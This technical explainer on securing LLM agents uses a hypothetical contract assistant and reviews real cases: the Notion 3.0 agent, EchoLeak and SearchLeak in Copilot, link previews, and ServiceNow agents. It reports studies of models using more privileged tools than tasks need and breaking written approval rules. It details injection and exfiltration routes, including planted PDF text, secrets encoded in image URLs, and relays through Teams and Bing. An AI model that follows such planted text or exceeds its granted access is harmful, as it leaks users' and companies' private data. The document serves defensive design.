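According to The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025), the researchers disguised the PDF as a customer feedback report and wrote the hidden text to resemble an internal work instruction. In their demonstration, a user uploaded the file and asked for a summary. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, collected clients' names and revenue figures from a private list, joined them into one string, and put it into a URL on a server the researchers controlled. It then passed the URL to Notion's web search tool.

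Notion's search tool accepted complete web addresses as well as search terms, so it could act as a general outbound fetch tool. An administrator who checked only tool names might have allowed it while refusing anything called "fetch". In *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents*, Willison suggested removing support for complete addresses as a short-term fix.

By 22 September, Notion had improved its detection of hidden instructions, including those in attached files. It had also begun asking for the user's approval before an agent opened a suspicious or model-generated link, and letting administrators turn off web access. Administrators can now also restrict which addresses agents visit. On its help page, Notion advises giving each agent access to as few pages as possible and says no system offers perfect protection.

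Detection can miss a planted instruction that uses new wording, and approval works only if the user recognises a dangerous address. An administrator who turns off web access no longer depends on either. For the contract assistant, this means moving from Grant B to Grant C.

### Grant C: no outbound tool

Under Grant C, the agent can still find the rival's price, but it has no tool that can send the price to Calder.

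Theft needs two actions, reading and sending, so software can stop it by blocking the combination. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested such a control on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 simulated attacks. The tests assumed that the agent had already obeyed the planted text, then checked whether the control would block the attacker's tool. The control blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. Of the other 510 attacks, which aimed to cause harm directly, 60.4% still succeeded because a single permitted action was enough. Grant C also avoids this problem because neither of its two tools can change anything or send a message.

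The rival's price could still leak through the answer on the buyer's screen. If the chat window displays images from the web, the agent can include one whose address contains the price. The buyer's browser then requests the image from Calder's server, which gives Calder the price without any tool call by the agent.

PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes a leak of this kind that the company reported in December 2025. Its researchers hid instructions in a CV, and a user asked Notion's AI to update a hiring tracker from it. The AI inserted an image whose address contained the tracker's text, including salary expectations. Notion saved the edit before asking the user to approve the outside site, so the browser had already requested the image. Turning off web search would not have prevented this leak, because the request came from the user's browser. Notion fixed the flaw in January 2026.

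### Grant D: limits on reading and display

Matsuoka writes the conditions for theft as S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R. The attacker needs all five: access to a secret (S), a trigger for the harmful behaviour (T), authority to act (A), an outbound path (E) and someone able to receive the data (R). Grant C removes the outbound path through tools. Grant D also closes the path through the display and reduces the number of secrets the agent can reach.

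With a plain-text display, the buyer sees the image's address as text, and the browser doesn't request the image. The attacker could still use the planted lines to ask the buyer to copy the address into a browser, but the theft would then depend on deceiving the buyer.

The reading limit protects the rival's price even if the display has a flaw. For the question about notice, the agent can search and read only Calder's own contracts, and Calder already knows most of what they contain.

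If the buyer instead asks which packaging supplier charges least, the assistant must read both contracts, and only its lack of any way to send data out protects the rival's price. The buyer could still leak that price by accident, for instance by asking the assistant to draft a reply to Calder and sending it without noticing that the draft includes the price.

### Why a false answer remains possible

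All four grants let the assistant read Calder's PDF and write an answer for the buyer. Those two permissions are enough for it to report thirty days instead of ninety. Removing tools cannot prevent this, because the assistant does the harm by answering a question, which is its normal job.

*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested planted text with the same purpose in contracts, using twelve attacks on AI contract reviewers. Several were meant to make the reviewer report that a contract contained no commitment on service levels, and another was meant to make it report that the document could not be reviewed. Some attacks contained false claims about the scope of the review. Off-the-shelf injection detectors aren't designed to catch such attacks, but language models can.

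A model cannot always tell a false statement from a true one by reading it, so better detection would help only partly. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) formalizes this argument with two situations that look identical to the agent. Suppose Calder's PDF says that a later amendment cut the notice period from ninety days to thirty. In one situation both companies signed the amendment, and in the other Calder invented it. If the agent has no other evidence, it must answer "thirty days" with the same probability, *p*, in both. Its chance of error is 1 − *p* when the amendment is real and *p* when it is false. These add up to 1, so the agent can accept fewer false amendments only by rejecting more genuine ones.

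The agent needs evidence that Calder doesn't control, such as the legal department's own register of signed amendments. None of the four sets of permissions provides it, and too tight a reading limit could exclude it. A cruder attack, in which a hidden line contradicts a visible clause, is easier to expose. If the assistant names the clause it relied on, the buyer can open the original PDF and see that the clause specifies ninety days.

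### The Rule of Two as a test

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick way to check an agent's permissions. It recommends that an agent have no more than two of these three properties in one session: it can process untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a bank balance. If a task needs all three properties, a person should supervise the agent, or the developer should use another reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its third property also covers harmful actions that send no data out.

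Grant A has all three properties and fails. Grant B also fails, because `fetch_url` lets the agent communicate externally. To keep that tool, the company would need to have someone approve each request or allow only addresses from trusted sources. Grant C passes if the company counts only the tools. It fails if the chat window loads remote images, because the agent can then communicate through the buyer's browser. Grant D passes because the agent handles untrustworthy input and private data but cannot communicate externally or change state.

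*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) adopts the same rule and advises blocking outgoing network traffic by default. It observes that removing any one property sharply limits the damage from a successful injection, though this does not mean the agent is safe.

Meta's original diagram labeled every pair of properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, objected that an agent with untrustworthy input and the power to change state could do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers every sensitive system, so an agent without it could change only things that don't matter. Meta nevertheless changed the label to "lower risk".

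The rule is too coarse to replace the detailed grant. Grants A and B get the same result under it, although only A lets the agent email Norvale. The reading limit in Grant D also does not affect the result, because an agent that can read one private contract has the same property as one that can read 2,000. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says it does not cover misinformation in the agent's answers.

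Counting properties one session at a time can also miss an attack that spans sessions. Suppose the company later gave the assistant a memory, and the assistant saved Calder's instructions there while answering the buyer's question. In another session, the assistant might read no supplier documents but have permission to see private data and send email. That session would appear to have only two properties, yet the assistant could still follow the saved instructions and email the rival's price to Calder. The company would therefore have to treat anything the assistant remembers from a supplier's document as untrustworthy input.

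## Enforcing the permissions outside the model

The company's written policy now bars the assistant from using `fetch_url` and `send_email`. Disconnecting both tools would enforce this, because any request for them would fail. The quickest option would be to paste the policy into the assistant's standing instructions and leave the tools connected. The model would usually comply, but any request it did make could still go through.

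### Telling a model not to use a tool

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, compared instructions with software enforcement on 200 tasks in which the most relevant tool was one the agent's role did not permit. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to issue a refund. Three models chose from lists of 71 to 182 tools. With no guidance, they picked a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of tasks. When the instructions named every permitted tool and forbade the rest, the rate fell to 4.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B. When software removed the forbidden tools from the list, the rate was necessarily zero for all three.

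The test was harsh because the models had to call a tool in every task. Uppala also tried 100 requests that the permitted tools could not satisfy, and this time let the models decline. Haiku made no call in 99% of cases with either the written rule or the shortened list. Qwen made no call in 35% of cases with the written rule and 86% with the shortened list. Some models evidently follow a written rule well when they are allowed to decline, but a company would have to test its own model to find out whether it does.

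Newer models did badly on a related test. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) told Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to require explicit approval before any dangerous action on a computer. Given 59 dangerous commands written to slip past a filter, the models let through 89.8%, 94.9% and 100% respectively. These figures count a request for confirmation as permission, because Jing assumes an unattended agent would approve itself, so they would be lower if a person answered. Jing also presented each case five times at the least random setting. Each model's answers agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, so a model can follow a written rule in a trial and break it in use.

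### Using more authority than the task needs

Models use more powerful tools than they need even when nobody is attacking them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 544 invented tasks. Each task came with three narrow tools and three powerful ones, any of which could complete it. To change an employee's manager, for example, a model could use the ordinary personnel system or write directly to the employee database. A model failed a task if it used a powerful tool before trying all the narrow ones. Three models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed fewer than 10% of tasks, but six failed more than 30%, and Qwen3-8B failed 64.9%.

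Temporary faults in the narrow tools, such as a lost connection, made models more likely to choose over-privileged ones. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but it switched to a powerful tool after trying one narrow tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in 35. Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. It cut Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B specifically to prefer narrow tools, its rate of over-privileged choices fell to 27.0%.

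Parkinson and colleagues tested a simpler measure on the same tasks. They added a label to each tool's description, giving its class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. The largest improvement was on Qwen3.5-397B, where premature use of a powerful tool fell from 38.4% to 19.1% of tasks. In most of these cases, the model still used a powerful tool, but later. It typically tried each narrow tool once, met three temporary faults and then used a powerful tool, although a second attempt at any narrow tool would have worked. The share of tasks in which it used a powerful tool at any point fell only from 77.2% to 73.0%. Labels combined with an instruction to prefer the least privilege reduced that share to 39.3%.

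Agents also retrieve more information than the user asked for. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OVERACT*, gave seven models 720 requests in areas such as banking and healthcare, and compared the tools each model called with the smallest set that would satisfy the request as worded. The models averaged between 1.18 and 2.39 times that minimum. They called almost no extra tools for precise requests, but 2.7 times the minimum for vague ones. When a user asked for an update on their finances, an agent that strictly needed only the current-account balance also retrieved transactions, savings, cards and the account holder's details.

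Many people would want their savings included in such an update, and the scoring is deliberately strict. But human reviewers who looked at 340 of the extra calls judged 71.2% unwanted and only 11.8% wanted.

A written list of permitted tools almost eliminated the excess when the list contained exactly the tools the request needed. When Zhang and colleagues added spare tools to the list, the models used them roughly in proportion to their number. Written rules look more effective here than in Uppala's result, probably because the list included everything these models needed, whereas Uppala's tasks gave models a reason to use something that wasn't listed. Zhang and colleagues also had models list their planned calls and strike out any that the user's words did not justify. On the less precise requests, this reduced unnecessary access to personal data by 43%, though the models also dropped some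 calls they needed. Asking models to justify their calls without striking any out made the excess slightly worse.

A buyer who asks the contract assistant "Where do we stand with Norvale?" may therefore cause it to open all three Norvale contracts when one would be enough. Labels and instructions can reduce this waste within what the assistant is permitted to do. To enforce the limits of those permissions, the company needs software that can refuse a call. It can put that software in four places: the tool list sent to the model, a check on each call, the network rules of the machine that runs the tools, and the credentials the tools hold.

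### The tool list sent to the model

If the program around the model leaves `fetch_url` out of the tool descriptions, the model has no reason to consider it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the model's context, while a rule that denies only certain uses leaves the tool visible and blocks the matching calls. A shorter list also uses fewer tokens. Uppala estimates that a written allowlist for a registry of 500 tools would add about 25,000 tokens to every request.

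A model can still generate a call to a tool that isn't on its list. In the labelling experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B called a nonexistent tool in 96 of 544 tasks without labels and in 296 with them, often after an error. Those calls did nothing because the tools didn't exist. But Calder's PDF could contain the real name `fetch_url`, and if the company had hidden that tool's description from the model but left its code connected, the program might run the request.

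The list also does not limit what a permitted tool can do, which was the problem with Notion's search tool.

### A check on each call

Uppala's software is a proxy, a program that handles every message between the agent and its tools. The agent presents a signed token stating its role. When the agent requests the list of tools, the proxy returns only those in the categories that role may use. When the agent calls a tool, the proxy checks the category again, which catches calls to tools whose names the model invented or copied from planted text. In a test on a single machine, Uppala found that the proxy refused no permitted calls and took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to return the list, compared with half a second or more for a typical model response.

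For the contract assistant, the check must also cover arguments, such as the contract number given to `read_document`. Even then, the assistant can read a permitted contract that the question doesn't require. The check also depends on whoever issues the tokens and maintains the list of tools. Uppala's proxy does not protect against a stolen signing key or an agent that passes its work to another agent with wider permissions.

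A contract number is easy to check, but a command or code is much harder because there are many ways to write the same action. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that refuses commands beginning with `git push`, which uploads code to a server, but misses the same command with an option between the two words. Anthropic says such rules cover the form the model usually writes and are not a security boundary. In Jing's tests, a simple gate that checked commands against a set of rules reduced the success rate of 117 disguised attacks from 98.3% to 43.6%.

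An agent may also change something after it has passed the check. In an early version of Jing's system, an agent could get a script approved, alter it and then run it. To prevent this, Jing tied each approval to the exact bytes of the file, had the system check them again just before running it, and made each approval work only once.

### The network rules of the machine

Suppose the company later adds a tool called `run_python` so the assistant can run short programs to total prices and compare dates. The tool list still has no `fetch_url`, and the policy check passes each call because running code is now allowed. But a few lines of Python can request any web address, so an injected agent could send Calder the rival's price as before. Claude Code has the same weakness if its user restricts only the web-fetching tool. Anthropic warns that the agent can still reach any address if it is allowed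 to run shell commands, which are typed instructions that start other programs.

The company therefore has to restrict the machine as well as the tools. The machine that runs the Python code needs no network access, because the program around the model can pass it the text of the contract. The machine that runs the two reading tools needs to reach only the document store. These rules work without interpreting any code. Claude Code can run shell commands in a sandbox, which limits the files and websites a program can reach. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the operating system applies the limits to the running process and to every program it starts, so they hold even if a permitted command does more than its name suggests.

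NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes what happens without such limits. The company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, spent six months testing agents that ranged from coding tools to always-on assistants. The agents it managed to exploit typically had the same failings:

- People who had no business using the agent could talk to it.
- Its tools could run arbitrary code.
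- Nothing restricted its outgoing network connections.
- It could read passwords or access tokens in plain text.

NVIDIA does not say how many agents it tested or how many had each failing, so its account cannot show how common the failings are, but it does show how they combine. The testers often told an agent that they were debugging it or were administrators, and it regularly did what they asked. One agent wrote and ran a program that connected back to the testers' machine and gave them direct control. A second model reviewing commands offered limited protection, because installing a software package looks like ordinary development work but can run whatever code an attacker put in the package. Where the network rules were strict, the testers had to do everything through conversation with the agent, which made their attacks slower and less reliable.

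Network rules have gaps too. If a company allows connections to a site as large as GitHub, an agent may be able to send data to an attacker's account there. Claude Code's sandbox uses the site name that a program supplies to decide whether to allow a connection, and it does not inspect the encrypted contents, so code can sometimes disguise where it is connecting. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it, but an administrator can make Claude Code refuse to run them.

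File access also needs limits. NVIDIA points out that an agent able to write to a settings or start-up file can plant code that another program later runs. If that program is outside the sandbox, the network rules no longer apply to the code.

### The credentials the tools hold

`read_document` has to log in to the document store to open a contract. Suppose it uses an account that can read and delete all 2,000 contracts, and the company has carelessly put `run_python` on the same machine. The policy check limits a packaging buyer to 140 contracts, but it only covers calls to `read_document`. An injected agent could write code that finds the account's password on the machine, logs in to the store directly and deletes a contract. The network rules would allow the connection because the machine has to reach the store.

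NVIDIA's testers found credentials in configuration files, command histories and environment variables, which are settings an operating system passes to programs. Blocking the network did not fully protect these credentials, because the testers could gradually lead an agent into revealing them in the chat. A sandbox may not hide credentials either. By default, Anthropic's sandbox lets commands read almost every file on the computer, including those where developers usually keep cloud credentials, and passes on any credentials in the environment variables. An administrator has to block both separately.

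NVIDIA recommends keeping lasting credentials out of the agent's reach and issuing a short-lived, narrow token when a task needs one. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner, a stated purpose and a role limited to the data it needs. For the contract assistant, the reading tools could run as a separate service that obtains a new token for each question. The token would expire after a few minutes and allow only reading the contracts the buyer may open. An attacker who stole the token could not use it to delete anything or read the other 1,860 contracts.

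The token does not prevent misuse within its scope. An injected agent can misuse it without seeing it, because `read_document` will use it to fetch any of the buyer's 140 contracts on request. The token also has to belong to the person making the request. The most common failure NVIDIA found was poor control over who could use an agent. Several agents held one employee's credentials but answered anyone with access to the internal network, so a colleague could use that employee's access by asking the agent.

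### When two layers disagree

Different people often configure these layers, and the settings can conflict. In Jing's system, a planner proposes an action on a computer, a policy gate allows or refuses it, and a separate program carries it out. An operating-system sandbox restricts what that program can do. The 313 test cases included 54 ordinary tasks, and the gate alone refused none of them. With the sandbox added, the system refused 11 of them (20.4%).

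Jing reviewed those refusals one by one. Five occurred because the simulation that stood in for the sandbox had treated reading a file as writing to it. The other six were genuine, which gives a corrected false-denial rate of 11.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.2% to 22.2%. All six occurred because the gate allowed work in the workspace and in an area for temporary files, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the session's working directory. The sandbox would therefore block some actions that the gate had approved.

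Removing the sandbox would have been a poor solution, because without it Jing's complete set of policy checks still let through 30.8% of the disguised attacks. The sandbox reduced this to 7.7%. These figures also come from the simulation, so Jing ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Five of the 66 that properly tested it had an effect, or 7.6%. This rate is close to the simulated one, but the simulation had predicted none of the five, so it is a poor guide to which attacks will work. One of the five exposed a more dangerous kind of mismatch. The sandbox prevented writing outside the workspace on every drive, but it prevented deletion only on the workspace's own drive, and the attack deleted a file on another drive.

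The contract assistant could have a similar conflict. Its policy allows 20 contracts for one question, but if the token expires after two minutes, the store might refuse the twelfth. The buyer could then get an answer based on eleven contracts with no sign that any were missing. The model may also interpret the refusal as a temporary fault. The models tested by Yang and colleagues turned to more powerful tools after such faults, but this assistant has no such tools unless someone has added `run_python`.

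Jing recommends matching the sandbox's limits to the policy's list of permitted actions. The company could do this by generating every layer's settings from the same policy file, including a token lifetime long enough to read 20 contracts. Each refusal should also include its cause, so that the assistant can tell the buyer that nine contracts remain unread.

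## Outbound channels that remain after fetch is removed

With `fetch_url` and `send_email` disconnected, the contract assistant has no tool that can reach an outsider. But its answers still pass through other programs, and some of those make web requests. Researchers took data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot this way in 2025, although Copilot could not send email and could access only the organisation's own material.

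### Following each output to its end

To find such channels, the company can trace everything the model writes:

1. List every kind of text the model produces, including answers, tool arguments, messages to other agents and anything that ends up in a log.
2. For each kind, name the program that receives it, then any program that receives it from there, and continue until the text goes no further.
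3. Ask whether each program makes a request whose address or content depends on the text.
4. Ask whether anyone outside the company can read what each program displays or stores.

If the answer to either question is yes, there is an outbound channel. *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*, a security practitioner's blog post on trackr.live, also recommends checking every tool that the output passes through. Even when an assistant returns raw text, a terminal, code editor or ticketing system that later receives it can load an address in the text.

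Suppose staff use the contract assistant through a browser chat page and the company's messaging app. They can save an answer as a note in a purchasing portal, where suppliers log in to check their orders. The IT department reviews past sessions in a log viewer.

| Output | Program that handles it | Request or outside reader? |
|---|---|---|
| Search words and contract numbers | Document store | No, it searches its own files |
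| Text for a sub-agent | A second model without tools | No, but its summary can enter the answer |
| Answer | Chat page in the browser | Yes, it loads images, and the buyer may click links |
| Answer | Messaging app | Yes, it fetches previews of links |
| Saved answer | Purchasing portal | Yes, suppliers can read some notes |
| Session record | Log viewer | Yes, if it loads images from the answers it shows |

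All the open channels carry the answer, which no limit on tools affects.

### EchoLeak: from an email to an image request

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and Teams chats. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a way for an outsider to steal data through it, which they named EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the route:

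1. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions. They appeared to address the human reader and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's injection detector let the email through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. To make this likelier, the researchers had repeated the instructions under headings on common topics, such as staff leave.
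3. The model picked out the most sensitive information in its context and wrote it into the address of an image in its answer.
4. Copilot had a filter for outside links and images. Its answers used Markdown, a notation for formatting text, which usually puts an image's address beside its caption. The researchers used a variant that puts the address on a separate line, and the filter missed it.
5. The employee's browser tried to load the image. Microsoft's page had a content security policy, a list of the servers from which the browser may load material. The attacker's server was not on the list, but Microsoft Teams was. The image's address therefore pointed to a Teams service that fetches other addresses on request, and gave it the attacker's address to fetch.
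6. Teams made the request, and the stolen data reached the attacker's server as part of the address.

The employee didn't have to click anything. The email also told the model not to mention the email, so the answer didn't reveal the source. Anything in the model's context could leak, including earlier messages in the chat and files that Copilot had retrieved. The researchers had found a similar relay in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

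Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology scored it 7.5 (high). According to the record at GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, both organizations judged that the attacker needed no account and the victim did not have to act. Microsoft gave the higher score because it also counted effects beyond Copilot itself and a limited ability to alter data.

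Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Three days after the disclosure in June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. Victims could hardly have checked for themselves, because the attack would have looked to them like a broken link or image, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information.

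Microsoft took five months to repair the flaw. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that the company attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

The researchers' accounts differ on whether customers could have protected themselves earlier. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. But Aim Security's *EchoLeak* says that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails, which should have kept the attacker's email out of the model's context. That setting makes Copilot much less useful to anyone who relies on it to keep track of correspondence with customers. If the contract assistant likewise ignored every contract that a supplier wrote, it would have few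 documents left to work with.

### SearchLeak: a similar relay a year later

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) described another leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot, through its Enterprise Search feature. The attacker planted instructions in the search query of a link to a genuine Microsoft address, rather than in a document. As soon as the victim clicked the link, Copilot followed the instructions, searching the victim's mailbox and writing an email's subject line into an image address. A subject line alone can be valuable because services often put login codes there.

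Here too, Microsoft had a defence against images, which converted any image code into harmless text once Copilot finished its answer. But the browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, so it requested the image before the conversion. The content security policy allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's image search can fetch a picture from any address it receives, so it passed the request to the attacker's server with the email's title in the address.

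Microsoft's advisory on CVE-2026-42824, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates the flaw as critical but gives it a base score of 6.5. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Unlike EchoLeak, the attack required the victim to act. Microsoft's advisory lists the flaw as not exploited and says that the company has fully mitigated it and that customers don't need to take any action.

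In both cases, a trusted Microsoft service, Teams or Bing, relayed the data. The browser contacted only servers on its permitted list, but the list could not control what those services did next. Varonis therefore advises companies to treat any permitted service that fetches addresses supplied by others as a possible route for leaking data.

### Controls on displayed images

The surest way to prevent leaks through images is to display none. According to trackr.live, Google's immediate fix for an image leak in its AI Studio was to display the image code as text. With this restriction, a buyer who asks the contract assistant about a technical drawing must open the original PDF to see it. An assistant that draws charts would lose much more, because it could not display them.

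A company that needs images can serve them from its own server. Reddy and Gujral suggest a proxy that loads an image only if its address carries a valid signature that has not expired. The model must not be able to obtain signatures for addresses of its choosing, or an injected agent could get one for an address on Calder's server. The user sees only approved images, and the company has another service to maintain.

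Allowing images from selected outside servers takes less work to set up but is easier to get wrong. trackr.live recommends approving a specific resource the company owns, not just a server name, because an attacker may be one of thousands of customers sharing the same storage service. Even a rule that names a folder is incomplete, because browsers ignore the folder part after a redirect. The company can first run its policy in a mode that reports violations without blocking them, which helps identify legitimate images the policy would block. These reports cover only the browser's own requests, so they would not reveal a second request by Teams or Bing.

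Reddy and Gujral expect a strict content security policy to stop an attack like EchoLeak, but they ran no experiments. Microsoft's page already had such a policy, so the protection depends on allowing only domains that can't relay data to an attacker.

The company must apply whichever protection it chooses in every program that displays answers. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) lists eleven products in which Rehberger found image leaks, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google Bard. OpenAI added a check on image addresses to ChatGPT, but its mobile apps remained vulnerable, and the Mac app released in 2024 also lacked the check. The contract assistant's log viewer poses the same problem, because if only the chat page blocks images, an administrator who opens Calder's session in the viewer a week later could trigger the leak.

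Some companies may prefer to watch for leaks instead of removing images. Lan and colleagues monitored outgoing requests in runs without an attack and found no false alarms. Real traffic is more varied, and trackr.live expects many false alarms from chart services, for example, because they often receive a whole diagram encoded in an address. A detector that looks only for encoded text would have missed SearchLeak, which sent the email's title in plain text. A log detailed enough to catch a leak contains the leaked secret, so the company must protect the log as well.

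### Links that the user may click

A link sends data only if the user clicks it, but an answer about a contract gives the user a good reason to click. The link text can be "see the full clause" while the address contains a rival's price and points to Calder's server.

Checking a link's address before clicking isn't a dependable safeguard. In February 2024, Rehberger found that a planted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot retrieve data from a user's inbox and hide it in a link as invisible characters. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon dealt with a similar leak in its workplace assistant, Amazon Q for Business, by no longer displaying links.

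Removing all links makes answers harder to check, because the buyer can't jump to the source. The company can mostly avoid this by having the program around the model create the links. The model gives only a contract number, and the program checks that the buyer is allowed to open that contract before adding a link to the document store. An injected agent could still link to the wrong contract, but not to Calder's server.

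The chat page should show every address in the model's output as ordinary text. The buyer then has to copy a supplier's web address into the browser by hand.

### Link previews in messaging apps

Limiting an assistant to plain text does not prevent leaks in a messaging app, because apps such as Slack and Telegram can request the page at any address in a message to show its title and a thumbnail. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains that this request exposes the same data as a click and can occur as soon as the agent replies. OpenClaw, an agent used through messaging apps, was vulnerable in its default Telegram configuration. PromptArmor also built a website that records preview requests so that companies can test their own combination of agent and app. One example in its log is a request containing a name and an access key.

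Slack's and Telegram's own bots make some of these requests. Those requests don't start on the company's machines, so the company's network rules may never apply to them.

Turning off previews closes the channel. OpenClaw has a setting for this in Telegram, and after the change PromptArmor's test site no longer received the data. Users lose the thumbnails and titles, which matter little for questions about contracts. The loss is greater if an app can only turn previews off for everyone, because staff then lose them in messages from colleagues too. PromptArmor would like app makers to offer the choice for individual chats or channels.

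The program around the model could also remove outside addresses before posting an answer. This would protect the assistant in apps that have no preview setting, but the assistant could no longer give buyers the address of a supplier's website. The filter might miss an address written in an unusual way, as Copilot's filter did, so it works better alongside the preview setting than in place of it.

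### Search queries and services that fetch on request

The contract assistant searches only the company's own store. If the company added web search, each query would go to an outside search provider. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) tested an agent with web search and an internal knowledge base. A planted web page made the agent leak company data through the search tool. As in the Notion 3.0 case, the tool could open an address that the model had written.

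A search tool that accepts only words, and never opens a page the model names, closes this direct route to Calder, but the search provider still receives those words. If a buyer asks whether Norvale is in financial trouble, the model might include the value of the contract in its query. The company can accept this risk under a confidentiality agreement with the provider, or it can leave out web search, in which case buyers must look up news about suppliers themselves.

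The company should check whether the document store can act as a relay, as Teams and Bing did. Suppose the store can import a file from a web address, and the company has added the `run_python` tool on a machine that can reach the store. An injected agent could ask the store to import a file from Calder's server, with the rival's price in the address. The network rules would allow this because the agent's machine connects only to the store. The company should disable imports for the assistant's account. This wouldn't affect buyers, since the assistant only reads contracts, but if a later assistant files new contracts, staff would need to upload them.

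### Writing where an outsider can read

Data can reach an outsider without any unusual web request if the agent writes it somewhere the outsider already has access, or changes who can read it. Rehberger describes a ChatGPT plugin that could manage a user's code on GitHub. Text planted on a web page made ChatGPT use the plugin to make private repositories public. OpenAI removed the plugin.

In the contract assistant's case, the risk comes from the purchasing portal, where a buyer may save an answer about Calder as a note without noticing that it includes the rival's price. Calder can then read the note by logging in. The company can have the portal save these notes as internal by default and require an employee to publish them. This adds a step whenever a buyer wants to share an answer, and it relies on the employee reading the whole note.

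### Agents that recruit other agents

An agent that cannot write data may be able to get another agent to do it. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni demonstrated this in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for support tickets and other internal records. ServiceNow's Now Assist agents can find each other and work together on tasks that one cannot complete alone.

Costello created a user who could submit tickets but not read other people's. As this user, he submitted a ticket containing instructions for any agent that read it to copy another ticket's description into the attacker's ticket, with help from other agents if necessary. An administrator then used an agent that categorises tickets. That agent could not edit records, so the system brought in a record-management agent, which copied the private description into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker read it. ServiceNow's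 protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email data out.

The agents used the administrator's permissions because the administrator had started the task. The contract assistant uses the permissions of the employee who asks the question, so an attacker could misuse them in the same way by planting a document.

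*Conflux* (2026) proposes a stricter test. An action escalates privilege if anyone who influenced it lacks permission for it. Copying the private ticket fails this test because the attacker influenced the action but lacked permission to read the ticket. The test is hard to apply because it can be unclear who influenced an action. If the company assumed that every document the assistant had read influenced its next action, the assistant could not open a rival's contract after reading Calder's, and buyers could no longer use it to compare the two suppliers.

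Other designs share ServiceNow's weakness. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a household system in which text planted in search results could lead a search agent to instruct another agent that controlled the door locks. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case at a company, where an agent permitted only to summarise invoices passes a planted request to a finance agent but omits the read-only limit. The payment service can verify which agent is calling but cannot detect that the request came from an email.

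ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended. It updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, but left the feature on by default. Its reasoning is partly sound, because the feature is meant to let specialised agents share work and customers can configure it. But The Hacker News (2025) reports that agents on the same channel join the same team automatically and become discoverable when published, so an administrator could connect a harmless agent to a powerful one by accident. Costello argues that customers should have to switch the feature on.

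AppOmni recommends separating agents into teams that each contain only what one task needs, and requiring a person to approve each use of a tool that edits records or sends email. With separate teams, staff must sometimes carry a result from one agent to another. Approval interrupts the automation that customers bought, as Costello acknowledges. AppOmni also recommends continuous monitoring, which it sells, but an alert may come after the data has left.

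If the company has a purchasing agent that can email suppliers, the contract assistant should not be able to call it. A buyer who wants to send Norvale notice would have to take the answer to the purchasing agent and start a new request. The company's policy can include this rule along with those for the other channels:

```
DISPLAY      Plain text in every app and in the log viewer
             No images
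             Links only to contracts this employee may open,
             created by the program, not the model

MESSAGING    Outside web addresses removed from answers
             Link previews off wherever the assistant posts

SAVING       Notes stay internal until an employee publishes them

STORE        No imports from web addresses

AGENTS       May not call the purchasing agent or any other agent,
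             except a sub-agent without tools
```

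## How much protection narrowing has given in experiments

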